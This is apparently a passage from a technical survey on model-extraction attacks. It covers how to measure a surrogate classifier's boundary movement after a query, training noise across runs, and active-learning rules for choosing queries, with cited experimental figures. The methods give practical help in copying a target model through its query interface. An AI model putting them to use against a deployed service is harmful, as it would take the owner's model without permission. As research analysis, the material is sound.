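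Churn also stays at zero until some input changes class. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use a softer version that compares all the class probabilities, after dividing each model's probabilities by its highest one. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares how the gap between the top scores is distributed in different training runs. Both methods can detect smaller changes, but probabilities and score gaps can change when the boundary does not move. Two surrogates can also have the same distribution of gaps even if different inputs lie near each one's boundary.

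### Distances along rays and areas on planes

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between two models' boundaries along straight lines. They started from an image and moved in a fixed direction, in steps of 0.05, until the model's prediction changed. If the prediction changes at distance $m_1$ for one model and $m_2$ for the other, the boundaries are $|m_1 - m_2|$ apart along that line. Each direction pointed towards the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example, or a random input that the model put in another class.

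For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the average distance from an image to the first network's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. Training the second network on adversarial examples as a defence widened the gap to 0.63.

The same method can compare a surrogate before and after a query if the rays stay fixed. If the researcher computes a new adversarial direction for the second surrogate, the result mixes the boundary's movement with the change of direction. Steps of 0.05 would also hide smaller movements, but bisection on the surrogates can locate the crossings more precisely without using any queries. The method still misses changes in the boundary between the rays or beyond the first crossing.

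Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared areas instead. Any three images define a plane through input space, and the researchers used both models to label 2,500 points on each plane. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which the models agree, averaged over 500 planes, which takes 1.25 million predictions per model. The table gives scores for pairs of networks with the same design, both trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent.

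| Network | Test accuracy | Reproducibility score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% |
| VGG-19 | 93.13% | 80.92% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% |

Two ResNet-18 networks with this accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, yet they disagreed on about 16% of the points on the planes. The planes therefore reveal disagreements at points between images, which a test set would miss. But the planes are two-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space, and a query could easily move the boundary somewhere that none of the 500 planes reaches.

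The measured movement also depends on which images are compared. Somepalli and colleagues found large, smooth decision regions with few features on planes drawn through images with shuffled pixels. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output for almost all images of random pixels. A reference set of such images therefore covers little of the boundary, and a slight shift in the scores could change most of its labels.

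### Gradients and transfer rates

Researchers also compare models by the directions of their gradients. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) computes the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At a point on the boundary, the gradient of the score gap gives the boundary's orientation but not its position. For a linear surrogate $w \cdot x + b$, changing only $b$ can move the boundary any distance, while the cosine between the old and new gradients stays at exactly 1.

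The gradients can also change a lot while the boundary hardly moves. Tramèr and colleagues describe defences that damage the gradients an attacker would follow but leave the boundary in roughly the same place. An attacker can still get past these defences with adversarial examples crafted on another model.

The transfer rate is the measure closest to what the attacker wants, and Biton Dor and Mirsky use it to judge how well the surrogate's boundary matches the target's. But it also depends on how the attacker generates the adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method uses the surrogate's gradient at the original image and doesn't locate the surrogate's boundary, so the boundary could move without changing the examples.

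Large changes to the image make the transfer rate even less sensitive to boundary movement. In the MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, an adversarial example needed a change of about 1.64 to cross the first network's boundary, plus 0.63 to cover the distance from there to the defended network's boundary. The attack changed images by 5, so a boundary could move considerably without affecting most of the results. Measuring the transfer rate also takes one target query per example, whereas the other measures can compare two surrogates without querying the target.

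### How a change in the weights displaces the boundary

For a small change in the surrogate's weights, calculus gives the displacement at any boundary point directly. Let $\theta$ be the weights and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the difference between the scores of the two classes that tie at $x$, so that $f(x;\theta) = 0$. Training on one more answer changes the weights by $\delta\theta$, and the boundary point moves to $x + \delta x$. The scores must still tie there:

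$$f(x+\delta x;\, \theta+\delta\theta) = 0.$$

Expanding this to first order and using $f(x;\theta)=0$ gives

$$\nabla_x f \cdot \delta x = -\nabla_\theta f \cdot \delta\theta.$$

This is one equation for all the components of $\delta x$. As *DiffCD* (2024) explains in a derivation for three-dimensional surfaces, it fixes only the movement perpendicular to the surface, and the point may also slide along the surface by any amount. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) resolves the ambiguity by taking the shortest possible movement, which is perpendicular. Writing $\delta x = s\,\nabla_x f/\|\nabla_x f\|$ then gives the displacement

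$$s = -\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \delta\theta}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the change in the score gap at $x$, and the denominator is the gap's slope with respect to the input. If the gap rises by 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.2 where the slope is 0.5 and by 0.025 where the slope is 4. A positive $s$ means that the boundary moves into the region where $f$ is positive, shrinking the region assigned to that class.

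In one dimension, take $f(x) = wx + b$ with $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, which puts the boundary at 0.5. If $b$ rises by 0.15, the first-order formula gives $s = -0.15$ and a new boundary at 0.35, which is exact. If $w$ rises to 1.1 instead, with $b$ still at $-0.5$, the formula gives $s = -0.05$ and a boundary at 0.45, close to the true value of 0.4545. If $w$ rises to 2, the formula gives a boundary at 0 instead of the true 0.25, because the change is too large for a first-order estimate.

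*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar formula for how fast the boundary moves away from a given image during training. This version also covers other measures of distance. For example, if an attack limits the largest change to any pixel, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the square root of the sum of their squares.

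The displacement also shows why churn depends on the reference set. If reference inputs have density $p(x)$, the share of labels that change is approximately

$$\int_{f(x)=0} |s(x)|\, p(x)\, dA,$$

where the integral runs over the whole boundary. A long displacement counts for nothing where there are no reference inputs, and a tiny one counts heavily where they are dense.

### Where the formula fails

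The formula requires a small $\delta\theta$, but retraining from scratch usually changes every weight by a large amount. Two networks can even have identical boundaries and very different weights, if they contain the same neurons in a different order. The formula would then predict a displacement where there is none. The formula is more useful when the attacker starts from the current weights and trains a little further. Even then, the attacker can only estimate $\delta\theta$ before the target model answers the query.

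The formula also requires the slopes to exist. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the slope is undefined on a crease because it differs from one side to the other. The same is true where three classes tie. If the slope with respect to the input is close to zero, the formula gives a very large displacement, and the real boundary is unlikely to move that far.

Xu and colleagues discuss two further problems with following the boundary point nearest to an image. As the boundary moves, the nearest point may suddenly switch to a distant part of it. They avoid this by following a point that needs to be the nearest only within its own neighbourhood. The boundary may also change shape so much that the point disappears, for example when a small pocket of one class closes up, and the speed typically becomes infinite as this happens. When an answer creates a new pocket, the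 formula can't be applied there because no boundary point existed beforehand.

Finding boundary points takes computing time but no queries. Xu and colleagues used an adversarial attack that treats the boundary as flat at each iteration. With 100 iterations and a limit on the change to each pixel, it found good points for about 85% of correctly classified images. Each iteration computes one gradient per class, so finding one point for a ten-class surrogate takes about 1,000 gradients.

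### How much surrogates vary from one training run to the next

Suppose an extra query changes the surrogate's labels on 0.05% of inputs, or about 5 of 10,000 test images, and each change brings the surrogate into line with the target. Agreement then rises by 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that retraining with another random seed typically shifts agreement by 0.5 points (one standard deviation). A researcher trains $n$ surrogates with the extra query and $n$ without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$, so the effect equals two standard errors when

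$$n = \frac{8 \times 0.5^2}{0.05^2} = 800.$$

That makes 1,600 training runs to assess one query. Even then, an effect of exactly this size would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time. For it to pass four times in five, the researcher would need about 1,600 runs in each arm. Comparing batches of queries takes far fewer runs. If the effects of ten such queries simply added up, agreement would rise by 0.5 points, and eight runs in each arm would be enough.

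*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) helps us judge how realistic a shift of 0.5 points is, because it trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data. The table shows how much their accuracy varied and how often two runs disagreed on a test image. The last column applies the calculation above to an effect of 0.05 points, assuming that a surrogate's agreement varies about as much as a classifier's accuracy.

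| Network and data | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Churn between runs | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 20.1% | 590 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7% | 220 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8% | 100 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.10 | 20.7% | 30 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.046 | 0.56% | 7 |

The figure of 0.5 is therefore near the top of the measured range, and digit surrogates might need only a few runs. But accuracy and agreement are averages in which many changes cancel out. Measuring churn directly shows that retraining the ResNet-14 changes about 1,070 labels in 10,000, which hides the five that the query changed.

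Redrawing the training set also changes many predicted labels without much effect on accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on random redraws of the same chemistry data that shared about 40% of their examples. On nine datasets, the paired classifiers' accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of their predictions differed.

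### Matched seeds and warm starts

One remedy is to train both surrogates with the same random choices. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. On a CPU, churn was 7.96% with nothing fixed, 5.74% with the starting weights fixed, 7.87% with the image order fixed, and zero with both fixed. On a GPU, churn was still 3.7% with both fixed, because the hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order and the resulting rounding differences grow during training.

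Jagielski and colleagues saw a smaller benefit when they fixed both sources of randomness while copying a clothing classifier on a GPU. Agreement rose from 93.4% to 93.7% on test images and from 67.1% to 73.6% on adversarial examples. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites randomness in training both the target and the copy as a limit on how closely trained surrogates can match the target.

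Adding a query also undoes some of the matching, even on a CPU, because the new example alters at least one training step. Even a tiny change can make two runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight of a ResNet-14 by the smallest amount the computer can represent and kept everything else the same. In one test, the two networks' accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass through the data and 10.42 points apart after three. Their accuracies were nearly equal again by the end of training, but networks whose starting weights differed only by one such change disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost as many as when all sources of randomness varied.

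With exact matching, the extra query caused every difference between the two surrogates, but almost any trivial change might have caused just as many. A researcher could check this by adding a copy of an existing training input instead. *SoK* recommends a similar comparison for explanations, measuring an attack with and without them while keeping everything else the same.

Matching still helps if it makes the two surrogates' errors rise and fall together. If their agreement scores have correlation $r$, the number of pairs needed falls from 800 to $800(1-r)$, which is 80 when $r = 0.9$. Linear surrogates don't have this problem. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a linear model's starting weights, none of its test predictions changed.

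For deep networks, the correlation may be higher with a warm start, in which the attacker trains one surrogate, makes two copies, and continues training one with the new answer and the other without it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how long a network remains sensitive to small disturbances. They copied a partly trained ResNet-20, disturbed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with identical random choices. They then measured the barrier between the two, which is how much the error rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other.

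At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, created a barrier. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less stable.

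Summers and Dinneen found a much slower improvement. When they trained a network identically for the first 50 of its 500 passes through the data and then introduced randomness, its final accuracy varied across runs nearly as much as when the randomness was there from the start. Their randomness continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. An extra query falls somewhere between the two, since it has a small effect each time but recurs in every pass.

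The barrier also does not measure the decision boundary. Kwok and colleagues note that two networks with no barrier between them can still treat individual inputs differently. Because of the warm start, the result describes how one existing surrogate responds to an answer, while many of the attacks train a new surrogate from scratch after each batch.

Averaging the predictions of several surrogates reduces the noise more directly. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, churn fell from 10.7% for single networks to 4.1% for groups of five and 2.0% for groups of 20. But this doesn't save training runs when measuring average agreement. Groups of ten networks had a standard deviation of 0.11 points in accuracy, whereas averaging the accuracies of ten separate networks would give a standard error of 0.08. Combining five snapshots from one training run takes less computation and lowered the standard deviation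 from 0.26 to 0.19. By the earlier formula, that cuts the runs needed in each arm from about 220 to 120.

### Movement and improvement

A boundary can move a long way and end up no closer to the target's. If the target's boundary is at 0.3 and the surrogate's moves from 0.5 to 0.1, it has moved by 0.4 and is still 0.2 away. Along any ray, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the surrogate's boundary before and after the query, and let $t$ be the target's. Then

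$$\text{movement} = |m_1 - m_0|, \qquad \text{improvement} = |m_0 - t| - |m_1 - t|.$$

The target model's answer to a query can't improve the surrogate by more than it moves the surrogate's boundary, so an answer that doesn't move the boundary brings no improvement. But a large movement may improve the surrogate a lot, harm it by the same amount, or leave it no better overall.

The same distinction applies to labels. If five labels change and all five now match the target's labels, agreement rises by five images in 10,000. If three changes are corrections and two are new mistakes, churn is the same but agreement rises by only one image. With the same noise as before, detecting a one-image rise at two standard errors takes 20,000 training runs in each arm, compared with 800 for a five-image rise. With more than two classes, a label can also change from one wrong class to another, which adds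 to churn but leaves agreement unchanged.

Xu and colleagues observed such mixed effects in a single update. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and applied one step of adversarial training to each, which is meant to push the boundary away from the training images. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images nearest to it in one classifier and 29.4% in the other, even though the update used those images. The experiment had no target model, but a surrogate's boundary could similarly move toward the target's in some places and away from it in others.

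An attacker can measure how far the surrogate's boundary has moved without querying the target, but needs the target's answers to measure whether the surrogate has improved. Checking agreement on 10,000 images takes 10,000 queries, more than the whole attack on MetaMind's digit classifier used, although the attacker can reuse the answers to check later surrogates. Researchers who own the target can query it freely, so they can measure both.

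Even the immediate improvement can misrepresent a query's value. On the line, the counterfactual just below 0.3 moved the surrogate's boundary away from the target's, but it also ruled out every position for the target's boundary between 0.2 and that point. Labelling 0.25 as A and 0.75 as B would leave the surrogate's boundary at 0.5 but reduce the width of the range that could contain the target's boundary from 0.6 to 0.5.

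## Predicting a query's effect before sending it

An attacker can measure a query's effect on the surrogate only after the target answers, so choosing between candidate queries requires an estimate. For each candidate, the attacker can estimate how every possible answer would change the surrogate, then average these changes, weighting each by the probability of that answer. These probabilities usually have to come from the surrogate itself, so a poor surrogate also produces poor predictions of a query's effect.

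### The effect of one training step

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the surrogate's score $f(x;\theta)$ gives class B the probability $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the target answers B to the query $x_q$, and 0 if it answers A. The logistic loss on this answer is

$$\ell = -y\log p(x_q) - (1-y)\log(1-p(x_q)),$$

and its slope with respect to the score is $p(x_q) - y$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

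$$\delta\theta = \eta\,(y - p(x_q))\,\nabla_\theta f(x_q).$$

To first order, the score at any other input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\delta\theta = \eta\,K(x,x_q)\,(y-p(x_q)), \qquad K(x,x_q) = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_q).$$

The last factor, $y - p(x_q)$, is the surrogate's error at the query. The factor $K$ is large when the same weights strongly affect the scores at both inputs. If $x$ is on the boundary, dividing $\Delta f(x)$ by the slope of the score there gives the distance the boundary moves.

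The attacker can compute $K$ and $p$ without querying the target, so only $y$ is unknown. If the surrogate's probabilities are correct, the answer is B with probability $p$, which makes the size of the error $1-p$, and A with probability $1-p$, which makes it $p$. The expected size is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The expected size of the error, $2p(1-p)$, is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. The less likely answer always contributes half of this, because its larger error makes up for its lower probability. The errors from the two answers have opposite signs and cancel on average, so the attacker can predict how far the boundary will move but not in which direction.

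Suppose inputs lie on the line from 0 to 1, the surrogate's score is $f(x) = 10x - 5$, and $\eta = 1$. The surrogate's boundary is then at 0.5. The target's boundary is at 0.3, so the target labels all three queries in the table B. Each label moves the surrogate's boundary towards the target's.

| Query | Surrogate's probability of B | Predicted average movement | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
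| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The query at 0.31 moves the boundary furthest because its answer contradicts the surrogate. The predicted movement is much too low because the surrogate gave that answer a probability of only 13%.

### Overconfident surrogates

Li and colleagues justify active learning by arguing that adding inputs the surrogate already classifies with high confidence changes its boundary little. The formula supports this only if the target nearly always agrees with the surrogate on such inputs. Let $p$ now be the probability that the surrogate gives to its predicted class, and let $r$ be the share of candidates with that probability on which the target disagrees. The expected size of the error is

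$$(1-r)(1-p) + rp.$$

A surrogate is calibrated if $r = 1-p$, which gives $2p(1-p)$ again. The table shows what happens when it is not.

| Surrogate's probability for its predicted class | Share of answers that contradict it | Expected size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.50 |

If the surrogate is wrong half the time on inputs where it is 99% confident, querying one of those inputs has the same expected effect as querying a point on the boundary, assuming $K$ is the same for both. Uncertainty sampling would then have no advantage.

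Milder overconfidence does less harm. With two classes and equal $K$, a query on the boundary still has the largest expected effect if the surrogate is right more than half the time, but the order of the other candidates can change. For example, inputs with a probability of 0.99 and an error rate of 30% have an expected error of 0.30, which is higher than the 0.23 for inputs with a probability of 0.8 and an error rate of 5%. With ten classes, a surrogate can be wrong most of the time. The first surrogate trained on hand-drawn digits misclassified 81% of test digits, and if it was confident about them, uncertainty sampling would have rejected many queries that could have changed it greatly.

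Neural networks don't inherently produce calibrated probabilities, as *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) notes. A common remedy is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its predictions vary. *Dropout-based Active Learning for Regression* (2018) compared this variation with the networks' errors when predicting numbers. The correlation was 0.93 in one case and 0.056 in another, so dropout can predict a network's errors very well or hardly at all.

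An attacker can check the surrogate's calibration by querying the target on a random sample of candidates that the surrogate classifies with high confidence. If the target's label differs from the surrogate's on 10 of 100 candidates, the surrogate's error rate on such inputs is about 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. The attacker can also train the surrogate on these labels, so the queries still have some use.

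### Expected gradient length

Even with good probabilities, ranking by uncertainty ignores $K$. Expected gradient length takes part of it into account by measuring how strongly an answer would push on the surrogate's weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_q)}\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x_q,y)\|.$$

*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces the method to 2007 work by Settles and colleagues. For the two-class surrogate above, the score equals $2p(1-p)\sqrt{K(x_q,x_q)}$. Calculating the score directly for 1,000 candidates and ten classes takes 10,000 gradients and no retraining.

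Huang, Child and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*, tested a version that squares the gradient's length. They trained a network on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used it to choose from another 1,700 hours. A recording has too many possible transcriptions to consider them all, so they averaged over the 100 most likely ones. After they added transcriptions for 20% of the new recordings, the network's character error rate was 9.59%, compared with 10.84% for random selection and about 10.2% for two methods based on confidence. At 40%, the error rate was 8.67% with the gradient method and 8.68% with the better of the two confidence methods.

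The gradient method's ranking was uncorrelated with entropy. Some recordings with a high gradient ranking and a low entropy ranking were short clips of silence or filler words, and Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were useful examples or noisy outliers. An attacker who constructs queries has a similar problem, because querying a strange image with a large gradient may teach the attacker nothing about the boundary near ordinary images.

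Gradient length also measures only how much the weights would change, and a large change may barely affect the surrogate's predictions. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), which uses a related method to choose experiments on building energy systems, notes that a gradient gives only a local linear estimate of the change in the weights. This estimate may be unreliable for deep networks, whose loss can curve sharply.

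### Expected change in the outputs

To find out where a query would have an effect, the attacker can predict the change in the surrogate's outputs on a set of reference inputs. Expected model output change does this with

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|f(x;\theta') - f(x;\theta)\big\|_1,$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after training on the new answer. *Active and Incremental Learning with Weak Supervision* (2020) describes this quantity as an upper bound on how much the new example can reduce future error. A high score therefore allows a large improvement without guaranteeing one.

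*Active and Continuous Exploration with Deep Neural Networks* (Käding, Rodner and colleagues, 2016) avoids retraining by estimating $\theta'$ with a single gradient step. With two classes, the resulting estimate of the query's effect is the expected error at the query multiplied by the average size of $K(x,x_q)$ over the reference inputs. Like churn, this estimate depends on which reference inputs the attacker chooses.

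To save time, the researchers considered only the most likely answer instead of averaging over all possible answers. In the two-class calculation, this leaves out half of the expected change. It also leaves out the case where the target contradicts a confident surrogate, which is the case an attacker most wants to find.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network had already learned ten classes, and the method chose from a pool containing those ten and ten new ones. It beat random selection and several uncertainty rules at almost every step. But it chose between sets of 25 images that the researchers had already sorted by true class, and an attacker couldn't form such sets without first querying the images.

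### Influence functions

A single gradient step ignores how strongly the earlier answers resist a change. Influence functions account for this with the curvature of the training loss. In the usual first-order formula, adding the answer $y$ to a training set of $n$ examples changes the loss at another input $x_j$ by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_j)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_q,y),$$

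where $H_\theta$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions that the earlier answers already determine well. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, so the attacker must approximate the product. The formula also assumes that the surrogate has finished training and that the weights will change only slightly.

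*Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance* (2021) uses this formula to argue for choosing images with a large expected gradient. It treats everything to the left of the query's gradient as roughly independent of the query, so a longer gradient means a larger effect. To check this, the researchers chose 2,500 CIFAR-10 images per round and measured their gradients again in the next round. Between 2,255 and 2,488 of the gradients had shortened. However, the network had trained on those images between measurements, which should shorten their gradients anyway. The check also doesn't show that the formula predicts changes at other inputs.

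### Full look-ahead

The most direct way to predict a query's effect is to retrain the surrogate once for every candidate query and every possible answer. With 1,000 candidates and ten classes, choosing one query takes 10,000 retrainings, or about a week of computation at a minute each. A single retraining still may not reveal an effect smaller than the random variation between training runs. Repeating each one 100 times to average out that variation would take a million retrainings.

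Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, replaced the retraining with a formula. In an extremely wide network, $K$, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel, stays constant during training, so linear algebra gives the result of training to completion. Let $X$ be the inputs already queried. If the surrogate fits all the earlier answers exactly and trains with squared loss, the formula simplifies to

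$$\Delta f(x) = \frac{\tilde K(x,x_q)}{\tilde K(x_q,x_q)}\,(y - f(x_q)), \qquad \tilde K(x,x') = K(x,x') - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x').$$

The change is the error at the query multiplied by a measure of similarity, as in the one-step formula. But here the multiplier is exactly 1 at the query and 0 at every input in $X$. The retrained surrogate therefore fits the new answer and still fits all the old ones, whereas a single gradient step generally does neither.

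Real networks have a limited width, so the researchers computed $K$ from the trained network's current weights. Like Käding and colleagues, they considered only the most likely answer. On MNIST they started with 100 labels and added 20 per round, choosing from 4,000 candidates. Their method was more than 100 times faster than retraining the network for every candidate and produced a more accurate network. They suggest that retraining did worse because training a network to completion for each candidate is hard, and that a proper look-ahead might need to average several runs.

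In the same test, predicting the change in outputs from one gradient step did not beat random choice. This is hard to reconcile with the success Käding and colleagues reported, although they used different datasets and, unlike this test, chose between sets of images of the same class. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the kernel method beat all the rival methods throughout training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it matched or beat the best of them. The kernel method is still slower than ranking by entropy.

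### Expected error reduction

A query can change many outputs without correcting any of them. Expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001, instead chooses the candidate that should leave the fewest errors:

$$\operatorname{score}(x_q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_q)}\sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss at } x_j \text{ after training on } (x_q,y)\big].$$

The original method requires a full look-ahead. The attacker also doesn't know the target's answers at the reference inputs $x_j$, so it has to estimate the remaining errors from the surrogate's probabilities. An overconfident surrogate will lead it to underestimate these errors.

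Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, found a way to avoid the retraining. They used dropout to produce $T$ versions of one network, with weights $\theta_1$ to $\theta_T$, and estimated how the answers at two inputs are related:

$$\Pr(Y_q = c,\, Y_j = c') \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_q = c\mid\theta_t)\,\Pr(Y_j = c'\mid\theta_t).$$

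If the versions that predict B at the query also tend to predict B at $x_j$, then receiving the answer B at the query makes B more likely at $x_j$ too. Calculating this for 1,000 candidates, 100 reference inputs, 100 versions and ten classes takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do quickly.

The researchers tried two measures of error. One counts wrong predictions, and the other uses log loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are. Suppose the surrogate gives a reference input a 70% probability of being A. A candidate query has two equally likely answers, one of which would raise this probability to 85% and the other lower it to 55%. The surrogate would still predict A in both cases, and the expected error rate would stay at 30%, so counting wrong predictions gives the query no value for this input. But the expected log loss, measured as entropy, falls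 from 0.88 to 0.80 bits, so the query is still informative. Over many queries, the log-loss version made fewer wrong predictions than the version designed to minimise them. An attacker who ranks queries by the number of labels they should change would also undervalue queries like this one.

Mussmann and colleagues ran 14 experiments on seven image datasets and counted a win only when the difference was larger than the two methods' standard deviations combined. The log-loss version beat random choice in 10 experiments and tied in 4. It beat entropy in 7, tied in 6 and lost in 1. The differences were often small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over the whole run was 81.74% for the log-loss version, 81.66% for entropy and 80.65% for random choice.

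### Information gain

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) uses the same kind of sampled networks but no reference inputs. It estimates how much information the answer would give about the surrogate's weights:

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(\cdot\mid x_q)\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x_q)\big),$$

where $p_t$ contains the probabilities from version $t$ and $H$ is entropy. If half the versions give B a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the score is 0.92 bits. If every version gives 0.5, the score is zero. Ordinary entropy can't distinguish these cases, because the average probability is 0.5 in both.

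BALD gives the second input no value because it treats the remaining uncertainty as label noise. This makes sense when people disagree about an ambiguous image. But a target model without added noise always gives the same answer to the same input, so its answer can be informative even where every version of the surrogate is uncertain.

Mussmann and colleagues point out that BALD also rewards information about the weights that is irrelevant to the inputs of interest. They show that in a linear model it tends to choose the inputs with the largest values, so an attacker who can construct any image might query extreme ones. In their experiments, expected error reduction beat BALD four times and tied ten times, with the clearest gains when the starting data differed from the test data. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) connects BALD to expected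 gradient length by showing that, under an approximation, twice the information gain is at most the average squared gradient length plus a constant.

### Measuring how easily a label flips

Two other methods measure how much the surrogate would have to change to give the candidate a different label, instead of averaging over the possible answers.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning*, define the least disagree metric of an input $x_0$ as

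$$L(g,x_0) = \inf_{h:\,h(x_0)\neq g(x_0)} \Pr_X[h(X)\neq g(X)].$$

Here $g$ is the current surrogate and $h$ is any model of the same kind that labels $x_0$ differently. The metric is the smallest share of inputs on which $h$ can disagree with $g$. On the line, with inputs spread evenly and the surrogate's boundary at 0.5, the input 0.4 has a value of 0.1, because the boundary must move 0.1 to change that input's label. Cho and colleagues query the inputs with the smallest values.

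Like churn, the metric depends on which inputs $X$ includes. If $X$ covers only ordinary inputs, below 0.2 or above 0.8, every candidate in between has a value of zero, so the metric can't rank them.

The metric also doesn't predict a query's effect. A larger value means the surrogate would have to change more to fit an answer that contradicts its prediction, but Cho and colleagues treat such an answer as less likely.

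They estimate the metric by adding random noise to the weights of the network's last layer, at 51 noise levels. They then take the altered network whose predictions differ least from the original's, among those that give the candidate a new label. The whole procedure was only 3 to 6% slower than selection by entropy on five of the larger image datasets. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over random selection, in percentage points.

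| Dataset | Least disagree metric, with diversity | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.33 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| SVHN | 2.53 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.14 | −0.21 |

Some of the advantage may come from the diversity rule, which the margin and entropy methods lacked.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, measure instead how many earlier answers a different label would contradict. Their learner sees inputs one at a time. For the $n$-th input $x_n$, it finds the model $h_n$ that best fits the answers so far, and the model $h'_n$ that fits them best while giving $x_n$ a different label. The error gap is

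$$G_n = \operatorname{err}(h'_n) - \operatorname{err}(h_n).$$

When the labelled points on the line are 0.2 (A) and 0.8 (B), the gap at 0.5 is zero because a boundary on either side of 0.5 can fit both points. The gap at 0.9 is one half because a model that labels 0.9 as A must also mislabel 0.8, which is one of the two labelled points.

The learner always queries an input if

$$G_n \le u_n + \sqrt{u_n}, \qquad u_n = c_0\,\frac{\log n}{n-1},$$

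and queries inputs with larger gaps with a lower probability. It gives each answer a weight of one divided by that probability, so that inputs it rarely queries still count in full. This method, importance-weighted active learning, needs no version space, and a misleading answer can't permanently exclude the best model. It is also cautious. With $c_0 = 8$, the value used in the experiments, the learner still queries every input with a gap below about 0.29 after seeing 1,000 inputs.

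Finding $h'_n$ normally means training a second model for every input. For decision trees, which classify an input by following a series of yes-or-no tests to a final node, Beygelzimer and colleagues instead changed the label of the node that $x_n$ reached. Compared with labelling every input, the method saved many labels on network-intrusion data, a moderate number on the ten digits, and very few when telling 3s from 5s.

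Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the error gap to copy decision trees that returned only hard labels. They compared it with an older attack that traces paths through the tree. The older attack works only if the service identifies the final node and accepts incomplete inputs.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Queries with error gap | Queries with path tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
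| Adult | 81.2% | 80.2% | 244,188 | 18,323 |
| Steak | 52.1% | 73.1% | 1,334 | 5,205 |
| Iris | 86.8% | 89.4% | 361 | 246 |
| GSS happiness | 79.0% | 79.3% | 254,892 | 18,907 |

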